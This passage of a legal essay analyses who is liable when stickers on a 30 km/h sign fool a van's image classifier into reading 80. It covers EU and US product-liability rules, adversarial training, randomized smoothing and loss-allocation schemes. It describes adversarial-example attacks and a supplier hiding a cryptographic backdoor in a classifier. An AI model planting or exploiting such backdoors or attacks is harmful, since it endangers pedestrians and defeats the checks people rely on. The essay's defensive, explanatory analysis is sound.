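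Once the pedestrian has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. An injury from a crash at 80 in a 30 zone fits this description well. The developer can rebut this presumption too, for example by showing that the pedestrian stepped out so close to the van that the van would have caused the same injury at 30.

### An undetectable input and an undiscoverable defect

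Article 11(1)(e) looks like the developer's version of "nobody could have known". Under this development-risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. But the defence concerns a weakness in the product, whereas the delivery company's excuse concerned a particular input. The two can come apart in either direction:

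| | Experts could have discovered the weakness | Nobody could have discovered the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator could not spot the input | A tiny pixel change that fools an ordinary image classifier | Arguably, the trigger for a backdoor that someone hid with cryptography |
| Operator could spot the input | Large, odd-looking stickers on a sign in front of an attentive driver | A bold striped pattern, if nobody yet knew that stripes disturb distance measurement |

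The defence is available only for the cases in the right-hand column. An attack that nobody on the road can see may still exploit a weakness that any competent laboratory could have found.

Researchers have published work on the general weakness since 2013. In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that publishes warnings about security flaws, warned in note VU#425163 that attackers can force models trained by gradient descent to make arbitrary misclassifications. Recital 52 sets the standard as the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, so it doesn't matter whether the developer had read the note. A company that sells an image classifier in 2027 could find the weakness by running projected gradient descent on its own product, so it can hardly call the weakness undiscoverable.

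The developer's better argument is that this describes the defect too broadly. Perhaps nobody had published these stickers, and all earlier attacks had failed against this reader. The attack would then be new, even though it used an old weakness.

Courts faced a similar problem with infected blood under the 1985 rules. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood was infected, but at first had no test to identify which bags. The English High Court rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for a transfusion that carried HIV, because no test could have detected the virus in that donation.

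Under the English approach, the novelty of the stickers does not help the developer. The Dutch approach is more generous, but it may not help either. In the Dutch case, the defective product was the infected bag, and nobody could have found the virus in it. The sign reader, by contrast, did not change when the stranger put up the stickers, and the developer could have tested attacks on it in a laboratory at any time. The developer would have to show that even a thorough search with the best known methods would not have revealed that altered signs could cause such errors.

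The defence has a better chance when the mechanism is truly new. Suppose researchers discover in June 2029 that a certain flicker in street lighting makes cameras misread numbers, for a reason nobody had suspected. If such flicker had caused a van to crash in May, the defence might succeed. It would probably fail for a crash in September if the developer could still send the van updates. Recital 52 refers to knowledge during the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control.

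The defence under Article 11(1)(e) also depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be cured. A developer may truthfully argue that nobody knows how to train a fully robust classifier. That argument is relevant to what people may expect under Article 7, but a developer who makes it under Article 11(1)(e) in effect admits that the weakness was known.

An innocent developer has its best chance of using the defence when a dishonest supplier has hidden a backdoor in the classifier. If the supplier used the cryptographic methods that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022, there may be no practical test that would reveal it. But their paper made the general possibility public, so a court that followed the English blood case could still hold that the risk was known. The supplier who planted the backdoor can't use the defence.

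Some developers won't have this defence, because Article 18 lets countries exclude it under certain conditions. Inside Privacy lists nine countries that had chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, while Finland's draft left it out.

The developer might instead argue that the reader was safe when sold and that the stranger created the problem later. Article 11(1)(c) excuses some defects that arise after sale, but this weakness was in the weights from the beginning. The excuse also doesn't cover later defects caused by software or missing safety updates if these were within the manufacturer's control. If the delivery company refuses to install an update, recital 51 protects the developer from a claim that it failed to supply one. It probably doesn't protect a developer whose reader was defective when sold.

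### Whether the attacker's act reduces the developer's liability

The stranger's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what the developer owes, because Article 13(1) rules out a reduction where a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage. If the pedestrian's losses come to €300,000 and the court thinks the stranger was 90% to blame, a liable developer still owes the pedestrian the full €300,000. The court can reduce the sum if the pedestrian was also at fault, for example by stepping out without looking.

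But the product must have been defective, and a successful deception doesn't prove that it was. For example, a classifier that reads a convincing printed 80 as 80 is working correctly.

Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a "cybersecurity vulnerability", and there is a reasonable dispute about whether using stickers counts. The argument that it does rests on how official bodies use the term. CERT published a vulnerability note about the weakness, and the AI Act covers adversarial examples in its paragraph on cybersecurity. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 also defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include any action that could adversely affect an information system, its users or other people.

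However, the stranger didn't break into anything. The camera delivered an accurate picture of a real object, and dirt or a branch could have caused the same error. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI products, groups adversarial examples with sensor noise and image distortion. It describes them as a result of model weaknesses that matter even without an attack.

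Whether the stickers exploit a security hole or an ordinary weakness matters little under Article 13(1), because the weakness is in the product either way and the article covers third-party acts of every kind. The distinction matters more under Article 7, because safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements count in deciding whether a product is defective. The pedestrian has the better argument here, since EU lawmakers already treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter.

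### Why a corrupted traffic feed is an easier case

If the attacker leaves the sign alone and instead corrupts the online speed-limit data that the van's navigation system uses, the van speeds up just as before, but the pedestrian's claim is easier. Recital 17 gives the continuous supply of traffic data as an example of a related service, meaning a digital service without which a product couldn't perform one of its functions. The service counts as a component of the van if the van's manufacturer supplies the data or consents to its supply.

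A road sign isn't a component of the van. The public authority put it there, and the manufacturer doesn't control it, so the pedestrian has to show that the van should have coped with misleading surroundings. With the feed, the pedestrian can argue that part of the product itself was unsafe, for instance because the service accepted altered data without checking a digital signature. The manufacturer also can't escape liability by proving that the feed was sound when it sold the van, because Article 11(2) excludes that defence for related services within the manufacturer's control.

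The pedestrian still has to establish a defect, as even a well-protected service can suffer an extraordinary attack. The feed also has to come with the van. If the delivery company picks its own map provider and the manufacturer only made it possible to connect one, then under recital 18 the manufacturer hasn't consented to that service. Checking signs against a map feed gives the van a second source of information, but it also adds a component that can be defective.

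### When the delivery company counts as a manufacturer

An operator normally isn't liable under the directive, but it can become a manufacturer through what it does to the product:

| What the delivery company does | Is it a manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Uses the vans as sold and installs the developer's updates | No |
| Writes its own sign reader and uses it in its vans | Yes, under Article 4(10)(c) |
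| Connects a reader sold as a dashboard display to the speed control | Probably, under Article 8(2) |
| Retrains a bought reader on its own photographs | Only if this substantially modifies the reader |

Article 4(10)(c) covers anyone who develops a product for their own use. The company is covered even if it never sells its sign reader, because using it in the business for the first time counts as putting it into service.

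Article 8(2) covers someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If product safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must also create a new hazard or change or increase an existing one. Connecting a dashboard display to the speed control seems to meet both conditions, because a misreading that used to show the driver a wrong number now makes the van accelerate.

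The company's one technical objection is that the vans were already on the market, and Article 4 defines putting into service as the first use of a product that nobody has yet placed on the market. Recital 39 largely answers this by treating a substantially modified product as a new one.

It is less clear whether a company that retrains the reader counts as a manufacturer. If the developer foresaw in its risk assessment that customers would add photographs of local signs, the company probably isn't one. It may well be one if it retrains the reader for a country whose signs the developer had ruled out, and the reader then makes more dangerous mistakes.

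An operator that counts as a manufacturer can no longer defend this claim by showing that it took reasonable care. It would have to show that the product wasn't defective or prove one of the defences in Article 11. If it had only fitted a new cooling unit, for example, it could rely on Article 11(1)(g), which excuses a modifier when the defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect. That defence wouldn't cover the speed control, because the company's own connection allowed a misread sign to cause a crash.

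### Older vans and the Danish surgical robot

Most vans on European roads will remain under the 1985 rules for years. In *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022) examined how those rules would work in Denmark if an unidentified attacker caused a surgical robot to injure a patient. They had no decided case of this kind, so they reasoned from legislation and judgments about other products. The attacks they considered tamper with the robot's commands, control or sensor feedback, so they resemble hacking more than stickers on a sign do.

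Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja conclude that the patient has a good chance of winning a claim against the manufacturer, even though the hospital bought the robot. The patient may expect an operation to fail because of human mistakes or mechanical faults, but not because of an attacker. The manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the standard is the knowledge of the whole industry, so they think only extraordinary attacks would qualify for this defence. A previously unknown software flaw wouldn't be enough, because everyone knows that such flaws turn up.

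Danish courts also hold that a product isn't defective if its danger is both known and unavoidable, which is why a smoker with cancer lost a case against a tobacco company. The danger must be known for that particular product, so a vague awareness that computers can be hacked isn't enough. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja doubt that a maker of surgical robots could meet both conditions, because the public doesn't know about attacks on these robots and good defences can stop some of them. The developer of a sign reader might have a stronger case, because no known training method removes the weakness. But a map check or a speed cap could still prevent the crash, so the danger to the pedestrian is avoidable.

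The 1985 rules make proof harder for the claimant than the new directive does, because they contain none of its presumptions. If log files don't show what happened, the patient has to rule out other causes. Two Danish Supreme Court cases show that this can succeed or fail. In 1939, a farmer won after cattle that had eaten one producer's treacle died, while those that hadn't eaten it survived. In 2003, a rose grower lost even though the roses stopped growing crookedly after a change of peat. The court didn't accept this as proof that the old peat was to blame.

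The pedestrian's case would resemble the farmer's if every van with this sign reader sped up at the stickered sign while vans with other readers didn't. If the only evidence were that the delivery company's vans stopped speeding there after the company replaced their sign readers, the case would be more like the rose grower's.

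## Developers in the United States: could a safer classifier have been built?

To win a design claim in most American states, the pedestrian must show both that the sign reader was dangerous and what the developer should have built instead. No known training method produces a classifier that attackers can't fool, so the developer seems to have an easy answer, but its strength depends on which safer design the pedestrian proposes.

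State courts make most of this law. Many follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect means that one item "departs from its intended design", a phrase quoted in FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*. Every copy of the reader, including the van's, had exactly the weights its developer gave it, so a manufacturing claim would fail. The pedestrian can still claim that the design was defective or that warnings were missing.

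### Two tests for a defective design

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. According to FindLaw, the plaintiff must prove that a feasible alternative would have prevented the accident, not just criticise the existing design. *Restatement Third, Torts* adds that the alternative must have been available at the time of sale, so a training method discovered in 2028 doesn't help a plaintiff hurt by a reader sold in 2026.

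Henderson and Twerski, the law professors who drafted this rule, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position among American courts. They don't think consumer expectations alone are a workable test.

California allows both approaches, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, the jury weighs the design's benefits against its risks, considering whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. California's version of this second test favors plaintiffs more than the Restatement's does, because once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

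The pedestrian would prefer the consumer-expectations test, since nobody expects a van to speed up past a sign that says 30. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited that test to cases in which jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. The developer will argue that everyday experience doesn't cover how a neural network should respond to stickers designed to fool it. If experts have to explain to the jury why the sign reader failed, the developer will probably win that argument, and the case will depend on alternative designs in California too.

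### Training on attacks

The obvious alternative is a classifier that reads the stickered sign correctly. The standard way to make one is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulated in 2017 as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of L(θ, x̂, y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training images x and their correct categories y. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the altered image within ε of the original that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimum represents the developer choosing weights that keep the loss small even on those images. In practice, the training program alters each image with a few steps of projected gradient descent, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

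The simple sign reader from earlier shows why this can reduce accuracy. It scored the clean sign at +0.5, using 1,000 brightness values with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker who changed each value by 0.01 could lower the score by 1.0. Suppose 200 of the values are strongly related to the number on the sign and together contribute 0.3 of the score, while the other 800 are weakly related and together contribute 0.2. Adversarial training might set the weights of those 800 to zero. The clean sign would then score only +0.3, but the same attack would lower the score by only 200 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.2, so the sign reader would still output 30.

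Now suppose mud on the sign lowers the contribution of the 200 strong values by 0.4. The old reader's score falls to +0.1, and the weak clues keep its answer correct. The new reader's score falls to −0.1, so although it resists the attacker, it misreads the dirty sign as 80.

The extra computation in adversarial training comes from the inner maximum. An attack of k steps needs k extra gradient computations each time the program uses an image, so training takes about four times as much computation with three steps and about eleven times as much with ten. *Generalist++* (2025) used three steps instead of ten in its ImageNet experiments to save computation, and it reports that the computation required still limits adversarial training at large scale. Larger models and datasets improve robustness but require still more computation.

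### Current accuracy, with and without an attack

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones on three standard sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 categories.

| Test set and limit per pixel value | Best ordinary classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, under attack |
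|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

An ordinary classifier gets almost nothing right under attacks of this strength, so the gain in accuracy under attack is large. The table overstates the loss of ordinary accuracy, though, because the best ordinary classifiers also tend to have better network designs. When Bunzel compared networks of the same design on ImageNet, the robust versions lost 8.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on average, and only one of the 30 did better than its ordinary counterpart.

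Progress has slowed. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that record accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. The record stood at 75% in Bunzel's data. The 2023 paper also found that extra computing power helps less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Attacks on that paper's best network also produced pictures that fooled people, so part of the remaining gap may come from pictures that people would misclassify too.

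The newest robust classifier in Bunzel's data dates from 2024. A developer may have a better one that it hasn't published, but a plaintiff would have trouble proving that.

Even robust classifiers make mistakes that people don't. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time, as expected, because when two classifiers disagree, only one can match the person's choice. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They matched an individual's answer 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

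The pedestrian's lawyer can use these results to prove that more robust classifiers existed in 2026 and that anyone could download several of them. But those classifiers sort photographs of frogs and lorries, and were trained to withstand faint changes spread over a whole picture, not stickers. To show that an alternative would have prevented the accident, the pedestrian's expert would have to train a sign classifier to withstand stickers and demonstrate that it reads this particular sign as 30.

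### A guarantee within a radius

Adversarial training comes without a guarantee, because an attack that nobody tried may still work. Randomized smoothing provides one. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If a share p_A of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, and p_A is more than half, then no perturbation with a straight-line length below

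R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can change it. Here σ is the strength of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations: 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies as 30. Then R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The formula works because a perturbation of length r shifts all the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the share labeled as 30 falls to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. For r = 0.2, that is Φ(0.48), or about 68%. The share falls to 50% only at r = 0.32.

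This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, but it covers only changes much smaller than a sticker. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a perturbation of length √3, or about 1.73, which is more than five times the radius. Even with noise as strong as the full brightness range (σ = 1) and 99.9% agreement, R is only 3.09, enough to cover three such pixels, while the stickers on the sign cover hundreds.

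Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard procedure that runs the classifier up to 100,000 times per ImageNet picture. This takes about 110 seconds on one graphics card, during which a van at 30 km/h covers more than 900 metres.

Newer methods are much faster. Park and colleagues trained a second network to predict the result of all those runs in one pass, and its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that of a slower procedure with up to 10,000 runs. However, their guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the images used to calibrate the method, and an attacker's images don't. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Developers can therefore no longer dismiss certification as too slow for a vehicle,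 but they can still truthfully say that no certificate of this kind covers attacks that use stickers.

### Would the robust reader injure fewer people?

A sign reader that resists attacks but makes more everyday mistakes may be the more dangerous product. Suppose vehicles using either kind of reader take a billion sign readings a year. Without any attack, the ordinary reader misreads 0.1% of signs and the robust one 0.15%, and one in 100,000 of these errors injures somebody. Attackers alter 1,000 of the billion readings, fooling the ordinary reader 90% of the time and the robust one 40%. One successful attack in 1,000 injures somebody, a higher rate because attackers choose the place and the wrong answer. The ordinary reader would then cause about 11 injuries a year and the robust one about 15.

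ordinary reader: 1,000,000 / 100,000 + 900 / 1,000 = 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 injuries a year

robust reader: 1,500,000 / 100,000 + 400 / 1,000 = 15 + 0.4 = 15.4 injuries a year

The robust reader prevents one injury from an attack every two years, but its ordinary mistakes cause five more injuries a year than the other reader's. The two would be equally dangerous only if attacks were ten times as common, at 10,000 a year.

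These numbers are invented, and a small change in the ordinary error rates would reverse the result. If adversarial training added only 0.004 percentage points of ordinary errors, the robust reader would be slightly safer. But the comparison matters legally because, under the Restatement's commentary, an alternative design does not qualify if it would have spared this plaintiff but created other dangers at least as great. The developer can use that rule to defend an ordinary classifier if it has tested a robust version and measured both kinds of error.

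The pedestrian can avoid the whole problem by proposing a different alternative. Take the ordinary reader and add a map check that stops nine out of ten wrong readings from affecting the speed, whatever caused them:

| Design | Injuries a year, 1,000 attacks | Injuries a year, 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader | 10.9 | 19 |
| Robust reader | 15.4 | 19 |
| Ordinary reader with a map check | 1.1 | 1.9 |

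The developer could lose even if it is right that nobody could have built a much safer classifier, because a much safer product was possible. The map check isn't perfect, but it needs no advance in machine learning, and carmakers could have installed one years ago.

A Florida jury has already accepted arguments of this type, in a case that did not involve adversarial examples. In 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main theories of design defect were that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. Neither theory required the plaintiffs to show that Tesla could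 have built a better vision system.

A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), but it may not stand. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in a 9 July brief to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the $200 million in punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March.

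### Does software count as a product?

All of this assumes that the sign reader is a product. If it is a service, the pedestrian has to prove negligence.

*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar et al., 2018) asks who would be liable if adversarial examples made a consumer drone's image recognition fail and the drone hurt somebody. It found that courts had generally not held software vendors liable under product liability law for attacks on their software. It also found no standard practice for protecting against adversarial examples that a court could compare a developer's work with. The paper cites an argument that adversarial examples will exist as long as a classifier makes any errors, which raises the question of whether a manufacturer that used the best available classifier could be negligent.

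The second gap has partly closed. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to build common benchmarks, and the leaderboard behind Bunzel's figures is one. A court can now find out how a classifier compares with others on a standard attack, but there is still no established minimum score for it to apply.

Courts are divided on the first gap. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used an AI chatbot. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) report that the court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about its "ideas or expressions". The case never reached a final judgment on liability because the company agreed in January 2026 to settle several such suits, according to SoftwareSeni's *Beyond Section 230*.

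Other courts look at one feature at a time. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) calls this the "defect-specific" approach and traces it to a 2023 social media ruling, in which a federal court asked whether each allegedly defective function resembled something tangible. By contrast, according to SCOCAblog, a California state court held in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that social media platforms are services, so the jury that found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 never considered the product claims. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) mentions a gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another. The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues there that the usual tests for defects handle AI products badly because these products have "behavior" instead of a fixed condition. She proposes a new category of "risk management defects", a term that would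 fit a missing map check well.

The sign reader is an easier case than any of these, because it comes inside a tangible camera unit and the injuries it causes are physical. A theory by Mark Geistfeld, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), leads to the same answer even for software alone. Geistfeld separates information that reflects its provider's judgement, such as a short story, from information that is simply true or false. A reported speed limit is true or false, and a court can check it against the sign without asking how carefully the developer worked. The same reasoning should cover an AI assistant that misidentifies a drug in a photograph, though perhaps not its general advice about medicines.

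*Garcia* also matters for developers who supply only a component. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer because the complaint alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot. A developer that ships a sign reader with a manual and leaves the rest to the van's manufacturer can fairly argue that the missing map check was the manufacturer's fault. That argument is much weaker if the developer's engineers helped connect the reader to the speed control.

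The American Law Institute is working on civil liability for artificial intelligence but has not finished anything that courts could adopt. The institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* dates the project's approval to October 2024. The project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Geistfeld, one of the project's two leaders, said at the outset that there weren't yet enough court decisions to restate, so the institute is writing principles instead. It scheduled a meeting on a draft for 26 June 2026.

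Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI models that others misuse. The senators were mainly concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents, and a classifier that reads signs is hardly an advanced model in that sense.

### The stranger's crime as a defence

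Even if the reader is a defective product, the developer can argue that the stranger caused the crash. American courts call a later event a superseding cause if it is so independent of the defendant's fault that the defendant should no longer be liable. A deliberate crime by someone the developer has never met looks like a strong candidate. European victims don't face this argument in the same form, since the EU directive doesn't let a third party's act reduce what a liable developer owes them.

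The usual reply is that the crime was foreseeable, but almost any crime is foreseeable in the sense that someone could imagine it. Section 449 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts has a more useful rule. Under it, a third person's act doesn't excuse the defendant, even if the act is a crime, when the chance of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a theft doesn't excuse a company that left a bank vault unlocked.

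In *Stahlecker v. Ford* (2003), a woman's tyre failed at night on a remote road in Nebraska, and a man who found her there murdered her. Her parents sued the companies that made the car and the tyre. The Nebraska Supreme Court rejected the claim because murder was not the kind of harm that makes a bad tyre dangerous. The stickers, by contrast, make the van drive too fast past pedestrians, which a bad sign reader might make it do even without them.

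*Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) is more favourable to the developer. A woman died after taking a painkiller capsule that somebody had filled with cyanide. Tampering with medicines was already a known risk, since seven people had died in a similar attack in 1982. The company had added several tamper-resistant features to the package. The killer got past all of them, but the federal court found that the precautions were reasonable and the product wasn't defective. A developer that had tested its reader against published attacks and built in a map check could make the same argument after an unusually skilful attack, but a developer that had done neither could not.

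More recent law on software is limited. In *Neville v. Snap*, parents alleged that Snapchat's design foreseeably led to the deaths of minors who had bought fentanyl from other users. According to SCOCAblog, the court let their product claims go ahead because it couldn't decide that early whether Snapchat was a product. The ruling leaves open whether the dealers' crimes will excuse Snap. Marquette Law School reports that the Tesla jury found the driver 67% responsible and still held Tesla liable for its own 33%, but that driver had carelessly reached for a phone, which is very different from sabotage.

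How foreseeable the stickers were depends on when the developer sold the reader. By 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues could cite a published attack that used stickers on stop signs, so a developer selling a reader in 2026 can't call the idea unimaginable. The developer can point out that published attacks mostly failed against commercial cars and that nobody has recorded a criminal using one. Those facts bear on how much money the developer should have spent guarding against the risk, but they are weak grounds for calling the crime a superseding cause, particularly if the pedestrian proposes a map check that the risk of ordinary dirt on signs would have justified anyway.

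The choice of alternative design matters even for cruder tampering. If the stranger had bolted a convincing printed 80 over the 30, adversarial training would not have helped, but a map check might still have stopped the van. The developer would reply that a human driver could have believed the sign too, and a jury might well find that a classifier that reads signs as well as a person is safe enough.

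### Warning an operator who can't see the danger

The Restatement's third kind of defect is a missing or inadequate warning. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out made it not reasonably safe. This rule may not help the pedestrian, because the delivery company couldn't have recognised the stickered sign even with a warning.

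Advising operators in the manual merely to look out for altered signs is useless. But the company makes its important decisions before the van leaves the depot, and a more specific warning could have informed them. If the manual had stated that one reading can be wrong by 50 km/h with high confidence, and that the van should never speed up on a single reading, the company could have set a speed cap or bought a map service without learning to spot a sticker.

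A warning's details matter more than its length. A buyer can't act on "adversarial inputs may cause errors". Disclosing which attacks the developer tried, how often they worked and which functions failed would help a company decide whether to connect the reader to the speed control at all. The pedestrian also has to show that the company would have acted on an adequate warning, although some states presume this. If emails show that the company had rejected a map check as too expensive, even an excellent warning might not have changed what it did.

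A warning doesn't excuse a poor design either. Under the Restatement's commentary, a manufacturer that can reasonably adopt a safer design must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. A developer that could have built the speed cap into its reader at little cost can't meet this duty with a footnote telling customers to add the cap themselves.

Many states also require a manufacturer to warn customers after the sale if it learns of a serious danger and can still reach them. A developer that sends software updates to every van can reach its customers. Suppose that in March researchers publish a sticker pattern that makes this reader report 80, and in June the van hits the pedestrian. A warning from the developer in April would have given the delivery company time to switch off the link to the speed control.

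## Ways of dividing the loss between developers, operators, insurers and victims

If the delivery company took reasonable care, a court finds that the sign reader was not defective, and the police never find the stranger, the pedestrian bears the whole loss under the negligence and product liability rules described so far. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2019) treats this as the normal starting point in its report for the European Commission, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. In its view, a loss stays with the victim unless there is a convincing reason to move it to someone else.

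The reasons it lists are blame, benefit, control over the risk, and the ability to avoid or insure the loss most cheaply. In the van case they point to different parties. The stranger is to blame, the delivery company benefits from the van, the developer controls the classifier, and an insurer can spread the cost. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed four main schemes:

| Scheme | Pays the pedestrian first | Bears the loss if the stranger is never found | Has most reason to prevent the next crash |
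|---|---|---|---|
| Strict operator liability | The delivery company or its insurer | The company, unless it can recover from the developer | The company |
| No-fault manufacturer liability | The van's manufacturer | The manufacturer, and its customers through higher prices | The manufacturer |
| Insurer pays first | The van's insurer | The insurer and its customers, unless someone else was liable to the pedestrian | Anyone the insurer can sue or charge more |
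| Compensation fund | The fund | Taxpayers, or whoever pays the levy | Nobody, unless safer vans pay less |

### The cheapest avoider

Economists often recommend placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. Suppose that over a van's working life there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack on its sign reader causes a loss of €1,000,000. The expected loss is €100 per van. The developer has a fix that costs €20 per van and cuts the chance to 1 in 50,000:

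saving: €1,000,000 × (1/10,000 − 1/50,000) = €100 − €20 = €80

The delivery company could take its own measure, but this would cost €60 per van and save only €30. The developer's fix is worth €60 more than it costs, so the developer should act. Making the developer pay for crashes gives it a reason to do so.

Now suppose the fix requires a better camera and costs €120, while the company can subscribe to a map service that costs €15 per van and saves €70. The company should act. If the only options are the €120 fix and the company's original €60 measure, neither is worth the money:

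| Developer's fix | Company's measure | Who should act | Prevention plus remaining expected loss, per van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs €20, saves €80 | Costs €60, saves €30 | Developer | €20 + €20 = €40 |
| Costs €120, saves €80 | Costs €15, saves €70 | Company | €15 + €30 = €45 |
| Costs €120, saves €80 | Costs €60, saves €30 | Neither | €0 + €100 = €100 |

In the third case, the cost of prevention is no guide to who should pay, so the ability to insure matters more. A company can add €100 per van to its insurance costs, but few pedestrians would think to buy insurance against sign-reader errors. Charging the company also means it will disconnect the reader from the speed control if it gains less than €100 per van from linking them.

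In the first case, making the company liable might work as well as making the developer liable. The company would save €80 by buying a reader with the fix, so it should be willing to pay the extra €20. But it has to believe that the fix works, and developers have often reported success rates that fell sharply against a prepared attacker. A buyer who can't check the developer's claim may refuse to pay for the fix, which is a good reason to put the loss on the developer when the safety feature is sealed inside the classifier.

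The two savings aren't independent either. Precautions and expected losses together total €40 with the €20 fix alone and €45 with the €15 map service alone. Using both costs €35, and if the map service still stops 70% of the remaining losses, €6 of expected loss is left, for a total of €41. The map service is well worth buying without the fix, but adding it to the fix raises the total by €1, so a court can't identify the cheapest avoider by looking at one party's options.

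All these figures are invented. In practice, the principle is most useful for asking who controls what. The Expert Group observes that the owner of an ordinary car used to be the obvious one to hold liable, because the owner decided how to use and maintain it. In an autonomous car, the producer's software chooses the route and speed, so the producer may be the better one to hold liable.

### Strict liability for the operator

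The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) contained a draft regulation that would have made operators of listed high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. Parliament adopted the text by 626 votes to 25, but only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and it never proposed this regulation. The Commission proposed a narrower directive on fault-based claims in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

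If the vans had been on the high-risk list, the delivery company would have had to pay the pedestrian's €300,000 however careful it had been. It could have avoided paying only by proving force majeure, roughly an extraordinary outside event. The draft capped compensation for death and injury at €2 million per operation of a system. If one van had injured ten people with losses of €300,000 each, the cap would have reduced each person's compensation to €200,000.

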